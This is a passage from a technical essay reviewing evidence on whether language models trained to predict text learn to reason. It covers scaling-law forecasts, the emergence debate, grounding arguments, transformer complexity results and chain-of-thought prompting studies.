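A year later Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, and replaced Kaplan and colleagues' law with Hoffmann and colleagues'. The horizontal axis now showed only the part of the loss above the floor, which fixed the problem of the missing floor by placing a perfect predictor at zero. The newer law made the forecast more optimistic even without the new models, because it predicts that reaching a given loss takes less compute.

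Neither Google nor OpenAI had disclosed enough to check the forecasts exactly. PaLM-2's size came from a press leak, and its average score was close to the curve for any plausible estimate of how much training it had received. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times GPT-3's, and OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above its curve on school science questions, on it for HellaSwag, and below it on Winogrande and DROP. Its average was also on trend, although Finnveden had expected better methods and fine-tuning to raise it higher.

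Curves fitted to the GPT-3 models alone roughly predicted PaLM's average benchmark score, and curves fitted to those models and PaLM did the same for PaLM-2 and GPT-4. This is good evidence that GPT-3's gains were part of a lasting trend. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because by 2023 scores on the benchmarks were nearly at the maximum, and most of the benchmarks had never required much reasoning.

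### "Highly impactful, but banal"

nostalgebraist drafted a very different forecast in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) accepts that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of human abilities. It disputes the exchange rate. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take ten times more compute, or it might take 10¹⁰⁰ times more, and falling loss alone can't show which.

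Finnveden's curves predict benchmark scores, but nostalgebraist distrusted the scores because they reflect both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer from the prompt which task is wanted. Larger models improve at both, but people tend to credit the whole gain to better ability at the task. In an experiment that nostalgebraist describes, the pseudonymous researcher janus looked at GPT-3's failed translations from French when the prompt contained no examples. Often the model had not attempted a translation and had produced a blank line or more French. GPT-3 could already translate competently, and the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly indicated that a translation was wanted.

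From this, and from reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate every routine language task that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. Scale would make existing strengths more reliable without adding new ones. The models would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other skills and have little impact.

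The prediction of impact was right. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. But for the models people now use, the prediction about reasoning was wrong. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. A computer checks the answers, so models get no credit for text that merely sounds like reasoning.

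nostalgebraist was writing about larger models of GPT-3's kind, though, and the leading models of 2025 had been through much more than prediction. For those made by prediction alone, the claim that scale adds no new strengths is hard to test. GPT-2 occasionally succeeded at almost anything, and if one success in a hundred counts as having an ability, no later improvement can count as gaining it. For someone who wants to use the model, the difference between 1% and 99% is most of what matters.

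The forecast also ruled out sudden jumps in ability. The loss penalises a model most heavily where its predictions are worst, so training should improve the weakest skills first and every skill should rise gradually. nostalgebraist knew of one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic. Before publishing, nostalgebraist added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers. Its organisers had shown early results in which performance improved smoothly on two tasks and rose suddenly on two others at around 100 billion parameters.

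### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

Jason Wei and colleagues called such leaps "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Such abilities cast doubt on any forecast made from curves. The idea also encouraged some optimists, because the next larger model might be able to reason even if today's can't.

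Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the leaps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, it scores p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit, nats | Chance that all five are right |
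|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% |

When a model's accuracy on individual digits rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of answers with every digit correct stays near zero and then jumps. The effect grows with the length of the task. In a 20-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%.

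This explains how accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly. It also suggests that forecasters should measure the probability a small model gives to the right answer, even while the model still gets the answer wrong. But it leaves several things unexplained.

Multiplying the chances of getting each token right doesn't explain why p, the chance for a single token, rises or how fast. GPT-3's two-digit addition went from about half right at 13 billion parameters to perfect at 175 billion. When the sum is below 100, the answer is a single token, so there are no separate chances to multiply. Something in the model's calculation improved quickly between those two sizes. The model may have learned which digits the tokens stand for, or several steps inside the network may have become reliable together.

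Multiple-choice questions don't fit the formula either, since the model makes only one choice. Instead, the mark for a question changes from wrong to right when the right option becomes the most probable, for example when its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while a rival's falls from 0.26 to 0.24. Over a whole test, however, these changes should happen at different model sizes and average out into a smooth curve, unless the questions depend on a shared skill that the model acquires all at once.

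The assumption that errors are independent is also too simple. A missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than p⁵ implies, and the jump in accuracy is less steep.

Finally, all-or-nothing scoring is often fair, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one serious bug may not run. A model can therefore become useful for such work quite suddenly, even though its underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument counts against the idea that a new faculty appears from nowhere, but a business that needs correct totals would still see a sudden improvement.

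### How well the curves predict

The dispute was hard to settle while researchers had only a few models to compare. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a steep but smooth S-curve looks like a jump when it is drawn from five models spread over several orders of magnitude. They filled the gaps with 77 publicly available base models from 21 families.

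Model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They analyzed each model's scores on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second mainly reflected mathematics and programming. Within a family, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

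Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves to the weaker models and predicted how the stronger ones would perform. Four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, followed smooth curves. Models that did only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024, and these gave accurate predictions for 20 models collected by that September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

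The dominance of one general factor is some evidence against the sceptics' claim that scale improves recall but not reasoning. Among these base models, scores in mathematics and programming mostly rose along with the others. But the method predicts how a model will do on a new test from its known scores on other tests, so a developer can't use it to predict what a planned model will be able to do without first forecasting that model's general ability.

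Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) made the harder kind of prediction, from compute to score. It used 36 models of 11 designs and tried to predict the larger models' results from those of the smaller ones. For the overall score on a broad collection of tasks, the predictions missed by 6 percentage points on average when extrapolating to as much as ten times more compute. Predictions for single tasks were much less reliable. More than half came within 10%, but some missed by far more, and those for multiple-choice tasks were among the worst. The curves also needed some scores that had already begun to improve, because low scores alone gave little indication of when a steep rise would come.

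A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better overall, and by roughly how much. The forecaster can be much less sure whether it will have a particular skill, which is usually what people asking about reasoning want to know. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which studied models of up to 17 billion parameters, suggests that performance on single tasks is easier to predict when the training recipe is carefully controlled. Comparisons between different companies' models lack that control.

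### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues extended the method to agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. The researchers could not use compute because most leading developers no longer disclosed it. Instead, they used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, and used that rating to predict benchmark scores.

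Where they could, they made two forecasts, one for agents with a plain scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) and one for the best agents anyone had built. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing 500 real software problems, with their plain scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the median answers of 421 people who took a survey on AI progress, and with the best results that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

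| Benchmark | Curve, plain agent | Curve, best agent | Median person | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curves were too high for software and much too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a margin of error that ran to 2033. The survey's respondents forecast RE-Bench more accurately but underestimated Cybench about as much as the curve did. Other forecasts overestimated software performance by more. The AI 2027 scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading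 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The forecasts were furthest off for plain agents. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a run in which every model had only a command line and a simple loop. The best scored 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected plain agents to trail the best agents by 33 points, but the gap was about four. Developers were by then training models to work as agents, and the models seem able to do much of what once required an elaborate scaffold.

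The forecast had plain agents reaching 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a small standard scaffold on September 1, 2026, sixteen months before that date. But by then the benchmark had become a poor measure of frontier coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had serious faults, such as tests that require a function name the problem never mentions. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

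Memorization is a more likely explanation for those passes than lucky guessing, though some could be guesses. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged nearly impossible, and in one case its written reasoning recalled the release notes that named the missing parameter. The ability behind these scores has certainly grown, but the last ten or fifteen points are weak evidence of how much.

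### What the later curves measure

The horizontal axis of Finnveden's original graph was the loss of models trained only to predict text, so a rise along the curve was a gain from better prediction. PaLM was also trained only to predict text. With each later extension of the graph, a rise was less clearly a gain from better prediction.

GPT-4's scores already included whatever its fine-tuning contributed. Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models to predict agents' scores. By 2025 the horizontal axis was a date, which reflects everything developers had improved by then: compute, training text, network design, reinforcement learning and practice with tools. In Pimpale and colleagues' back-tests, the best method based on release dates had a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the best method based on training compute. Dates gave better predictions because they capture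 more than scale, so a score that lands on the curve doesn't show that scale produced it.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 illustrate the problem, since they share a base model but their scores on Terminal Bench 3.0 differ sixfold. Plotted against pretraining compute, one score would be directly above the other, while a plot against release date would suggest steady progress.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might prove too low because of models trained to reason. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models whose gains came from pretraining, and their measure of compute left out both later training and the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering. The forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, which is consistent with the warning, but results from three benchmarks aren't enough to establish the cause.

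This record gives the middle camp some support, since training on text prediction raised the average score steadily and the surprises came after developers added other training. Optimists can answer that the added training worked only because the base models had become so strong. Curves of scores against dates fit both accounts equally well, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary either the base model or the later training while holding the other fixed.

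## Theoretical arguments about learning to reason from text

Extending a scaling curve can predict a model's score, but it doesn't explain why predicting text should lead to reasoning. Some researchers argue that prediction must produce reasoning once it becomes accurate enough. Others argue that limits of text or of prediction prevent this at any scale.

### Why good prediction might require reasoning

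The argument by Radford and colleagues that a perfect predictor of text would also give the best possible answers follows from the way the loss adds up. They describe a task as a conditional probability, p(output | input, task), and ordinary text can contain all three parts. An instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation make a single string, and the loss on that string is a sum:

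−ln p(instruction) − ln p(English | instruction) − ln p(French | instruction, English)

Engineers minimise the last term when they train a dedicated translation system on the same examples. A perfect predictor has the lowest possible average for every term, so no dedicated system could beat it.

But the best prediction is whatever people would write next, true or not. If a tenth of the pages that pose a riddle give a wrong answer, a perfect predictor assigns a tenth of the probability to wrong answers. If most pages get it wrong, the predictor's most likely answer is wrong too. The argument also doesn't cover models that predict well but not perfectly, which are the only kind anyone can build.

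Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) tries to fill that gap by describing the order in which a model learns. Its rough figures are in bits per character, where one bit is the surprise at the result of a fair coin toss.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
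| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person who guesses the next character |

Branwen argues that once a model has learned grammar and common facts, it has already made most of the easy improvements in its predictions. Predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or that a dead character will speak as if still alive, each adds slightly to its prediction error. To remove such errors, the model has to keep track of causes, people and plans. Memorising is not enough, because a list of every sum on the web takes up more room in the model than a procedure for adding.

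Each such improvement lowers the average loss only slightly. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss of one bit on the pronoun. The full sentence has 73 characters, so the guess adds only 0.014 bits per character to the average loss, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

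An inference that saves 2 bits at one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.002 bits per token, but over GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens this adds up to 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes. If a model can store the inference procedure in much less space than that, learning it is an efficient way to predict the text. Training also adjusts the weights in response to individual tokens, and the error is large at the tokens where the inference matters.

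This shows that reasoning can lower the training loss, but not that a particular model will learn to reason. The model could reduce its loss by the same 0.002 bits by learning more surnames, which may be easier for a model of limited size. Branwen raised this doubt too, writing that the argument had never seemed convincing before GPT-3. A model might need more text than exists, or might keep learning facts without ever learning to reason.

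GPT-3's performance changed Branwen's mind. The essay says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it compares a figure in bits with one in nats. In nats, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter. The correction slightly strengthens the argument, since a smaller fall in loss brought the same new abilities.

Sceptics can point to chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with a search program that could only play chess, although people had once thought this would take general intelligence. Predicting text might also have shortcuts that don't require general intelligence. Text covers far more subjects than chess, so it is harder for one narrow trick to work everywhere, but a large collection of narrow tricks could still predict text fairly well.

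### The limits that GPT-3's developers expected

One reason Brown and colleagues gave for expecting pure prediction to run into limits is that it weights all tokens equally. This matters because a real model has limited capacity, and the capacity it uses to predict surnames is not available for arithmetic. A perfect predictor would be unaffected, since the same predictions are best under any weighting. Developers can keep the prediction objective and still put more weight on reasoning by choosing text in which more tokens depend on it, as they often do in mid-training.

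Brown and colleagues also thought that a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, should take actions towards a goal instead of only making predictions. Text contains many records of people pursuing goals, and a prompt can describe a goal, so a good predictor can often produce the actions a competent person would take. But pretraining doesn't measure whether those actions work. When a model predicts a correction to a faulty program, its loss depends on how well it matches what the programmer wrote, not on whether the program runs. Reinforcement learning can reward the model when the program runs.

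Equal weighting and the lack of goals are objections to prediction-only training, and they don't settle whether text is enough data. Brown and colleagues also objected to the data, because GPT-3 had no experience of video or physical interaction and so lacked grounding, a connection between words and the things they describe. They hoped that images would help supply it.

### Whether a model can learn meaning from text

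Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that grounding is necessary. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so they conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to support the claim that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult and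 asks for comments, it can only repeat praise it has seen before. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the problem the octopus faces in their thought experiment, which is to advise someone facing a bear with only sticks. In five unselected attempts, its advice included putting the sticks over one's head. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

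That prediction was wrong by the time Bender and Koller's paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. The GPT-3 paper had come out in May, and GPT-3, a pure language model in their sense, could add two-digit numbers. One can still say that GPT-3 does not know what "three" means, but Bender and Koller also expected a model trained only on form to fail any sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep expressing new intentions and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise, whereas a model that has learned a rule for addition doesn't need a list of sums.

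Real text contains more information about meaning than Bender and Koller's argument allows. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and then asking it to run one. They say it would fail because the code does not show what programs do. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Web pages contain many similar pairs, such as sums with totals and French phrases with English translations. GPT-3 learned to translate from its training text, although its developers had not specially equipped it to recognise translations.

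Another reply is that patterns among words resemble patterns among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numbers language models use to represent words onto the numbers vision models use to represent images, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. An octopus that had learned the patterns of English well enough might therefore work out which words go with which objects once it saw the objects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether such a resemblance would be enough for a model to represent the world. The original worry was that a model trained on text has no suitable causal connection to objects, and a resemblance between patterns doesn't obviously supply one.

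The answer depends partly on the definition of meaning. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), a text-trained model's representations lack meaning if meaning is reference, the link from a word to an object. They may have meaning if it is what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the way an expression presents an object. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a view close to Bender and Koller's, arguing that models have no intentions, but calls their usefulness "unquestionable". These two claims are compatible, since a pocket calculator has no intentions either and still gives correct answers.

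Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turned the octopus argument into a theorem. They start from the listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning M after hearing the utterance U, and split it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context C. The second is the uncertainty that context would resolve. From the total, the paper derives a ceiling on how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" to a co-worker. If five intended meanings fit the word equally well, the uncertainty is 2.3 bits and no system can be right more than one time in five, even after training on unlimited text.

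Cheng and Cotterell's theorem limits how well a model can guess at circumstances it has not been told about, but not how well it can reason about circumstances it has read about. The same limit on guessing applies to a person who finds the word "slab" on a scrap of paper. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation, which a language model can read, as part of the context, and a prompt can describe the building site.

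### Evidence on grounding

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) proposed that language learners need to move beyond text to perception, then physical action and finally social life. People leave much of what they know unwritten because they assume that others can see and hear the same things. Bisk and colleagues therefore expected a model trained on text to have trouble judging whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They thought even a model that had watched endless video would probably not know whether a paper plate or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one.

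Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, tested directly whether images improve reasoning about text. At each of six sizes, they trained two models on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of material combining text and images. One model received the images, and the other received blanks instead. Everything else was identical, including the captions, and both models learned only to predict text.

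The images made almost no difference to the loss on ordinary text, where the gap between paired models averaged 0.006%. Scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close. The models differed more on spatial questions posed entirely in words, on which the largest model scored 44.25% with images and 39.87% without. But even without images, the largest model scored almost 25 points higher than the smallest, more than five times the gain from adding images.

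Images helped most consistently with keeping track of where things are, following routes and planning how to rearrange blocks. On average during training, they helped little with physical common sense, which Bisk and colleagues would expect to gain most. On long block-stacking problems, the success rate was 16.6% with images (64 of 385) and 13.0% without (50 of 385), a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues trained only one pair of models per size, and the largest used about a fiftieth of GPT-3's computation, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

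Other comparisons also show at most a modest benefit from image training. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned scenes into detailed written descriptions and asked nearly 3,900 spatial questions about them. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with image training scored 45.45%, and the text-only model it was based on scored 42.57%. People scored 74.42%. On *PhyX* (2025), a set of physics problems with pictures, the text-only reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked from captions and scored 51.2%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, which accepts images, scored 45.8%. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so this result supports text-only data but not training by prediction alone.

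Experiments on models' internals also suggest that image training can change how they reason about text. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction in each model's internal numbers that separates images from text. They removed everything along that direction while the model answered questions in words. In Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on following routes fell by 27.6 percentage points, but accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. In LLaMA-7B, a comparable model without image training, removing the same direction had almost no effect on route-following.

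However, when Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of change to text-only Qwen models, it already harmed spatial reasoning much more than logic. Some models apparently develop a similar spatial structure from text alone, and image training strengthens it. The experiment shows which internal structure a model uses, but it does not rule out that a model without that structure could solve the same problems another way.

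Physical interaction has not yet provided the general understanding that Bisk and colleagues hoped for. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train image-capable models in a simulated environment. The models improved at the task they practised, but not reliably at related tasks with the same physics. They had far less practice than a child gets, and it came after pretraining, so richer experience might still work better.

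Models that accept images get easy questions wrong mostly because they misperceive the images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, built from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included pictures. People had more trouble with mathematics than with pictures, while the reverse was true of the models.

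Extra reasoning did little to correct these errors. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with little and with much reasoning, and counted a group of four related questions as passed only if all 16 attempts were right. More reasoning raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts on another visual benchmark and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture does not directly show, and 5% to abstract reasoning.

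All the models in *Humanity's First Exam* could take images as input and had been through post-training, so their results do not show what text-only training can achieve. The results do count against the idea that models reason badly because they haven't seen the world, since these models were trained on many pictures of it and reason about text much more reliably than they interpret pictures. Robots and medical scanners need good perception, which text cannot provide. For problems stated in words, the evidence suggests that images help somewhat with spatial layout and much less with anything else.

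### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks from 2023 onwards that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong on long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that more training can't fix this without a major redesign.

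Real errors cluster, as they do in the digits of a long sum. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of the questions in Kelly and colleagues' test correctly on a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would get all 16 attempts at a group of questions right only 23% of the time. It did so 63% of the time because its failures were concentrated on particular questions. Small error rates still mattered, since Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

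Recovery makes a bigger difference than clustering. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 1,000 steps, but notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes. The chance that no mistake remains is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, compared with 0.004% if it can't repair any. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics that has passed formal verification, in which a computer rejects a proof if any step is invalid. Long chains of reasoning can therefore succeed, at least with tools and checks.

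LeCun's argument is more convincing as a criticism of prediction-only training than of writing one token at a time. During pretraining, a model only continues text that other people wrote, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Most writers also delete their errors before publishing, so the model may see few examples of someone noticing a mistake partway through and correcting it. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and rewards it when it recovers, still without any data other than text.

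### What a transformer can compute

A separate argument starts from the fact that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Branwen blamed this for the model's trouble with two-step sums. The model can process all the tokens in parallel within a layer, but each layer has to finish before the next begins. If the model answers immediately, it can therefore do only a fixed number of sequential steps.

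William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by showing that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. Networks of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, without the number of gates growing too fast. The class NC¹ includes all of TC⁰ and allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the length of the input. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

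Tracking a ball under five cups is one of these problems. Suppose the ball starts under cup 2, and someone swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to 4, stays there, moves to 5 and ends under 1. Each swap is simple, but its effect depends on where the ball was. With three or four cups, known shortcuts work in a fixed number of layers for any number of swaps. Nobody knows of one for five cups, and finding one would prove that the two classes are the same.

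A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap avoids the difficulty. It writes "4", then "4", "5" and "1", and each step requires only the last position and the next swap. The text acts as a memory, and each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

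Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for arithmetic and systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). If the usual belief about TC⁰ is right, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly would have to become impractically large as the problems get longer. A transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps. When they trained small transformers on such problems, the models failed to learn to answer directly but learned to write correct solutions from worked examples.

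The limit on a single pass therefore comes from the number of layers, not from training on text, and would be the same for a transformer trained on video or rewards. A model can also learn from text to write out its steps, by predicting worked solutions, as Feng and colleagues' models did. However, much of the web leaves out the working. A page that states only that 48 × 76 = 3,648 trains a model to guess the product in one pass, although the writer probably took several steps or used a calculator.

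These theorems also apply less to actual models than they seem to, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one result is left. Eleven rounds would handle 2,048 swaps, which is more than fit in GPT-3's context window, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. So the theory does not rule out that a model of its size could follow the cups without writing anything down.

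Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Branwen could not get GPT-3 to learn parity, the odd-or-even rule, from examples, yet parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer's depth does not in theory prevent it from computing parity.

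## Reasoning drawn from models trained only to predict text

Written steps give a transformer more computing power, but that helps only if the steps are sound. A model trained on web pages may be able to write sound steps but do so only when the prompt calls for them. Since 2022, researchers have tried to bring out such reasoning by changing the prompt and not the weights. The prompts have shrunk from eight worked examples to two tokens.

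### Eight worked examples

In an ordinary few-shot prompt for word problems, each example is a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working before each answer, which they called a chain of thought. One test question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model given answer-only examples replied 27, but when the examples included working, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and correctly answered 9.

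They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them on several benchmarks. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, later version | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
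| GPT-3, later version | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Writing out their working made the small models slightly worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. The largest PaLM tripled its score by doing so and narrowly passed the previous record of 55%, held by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. On questions that take a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without working, but on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several, working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

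Writing out steps might improve answers by giving the model more tokens to compute with, or by helping it retrieve relevant facts. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations on LaMDA, an earlier Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K when its examples showed only answers and 14.3% when they also showed the steps. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. The model benefited only when it could build its answer on steps it had already written.

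In another test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". All the examples it was given used two-word names. When it wrote out its working, the largest PaLM got nearly all two-word names right, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. It had learned a procedure that worked beyond the examples, but less reliably as the names got longer.

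Success can also depend on who writes the prompt. Two researchers could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that got it to do so perfectly.

### GPT-2 and the original GPT-3

Of the GPT-3 and PaLM scores in the table, only PaLM's are evidence about models trained only to predict text. PaLM was a base model, whereas Wei and colleagues used later versions of GPT-3 that, as far as they could tell, OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

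*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." After the model had written out its working, a second prompt asked for the final answer. The paper's headline result, a rise from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, came from text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. But the phrase also works on a base model: PaLM rose from 12.5% to 43.0%.

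Kojima and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 on MultiArith. Their results, in percent, give the most direct comparison of the two models' reasoning:

| Model | Question alone | With the phrase | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 3.2 | 2.2 | – | – |
| Original GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
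| Original GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
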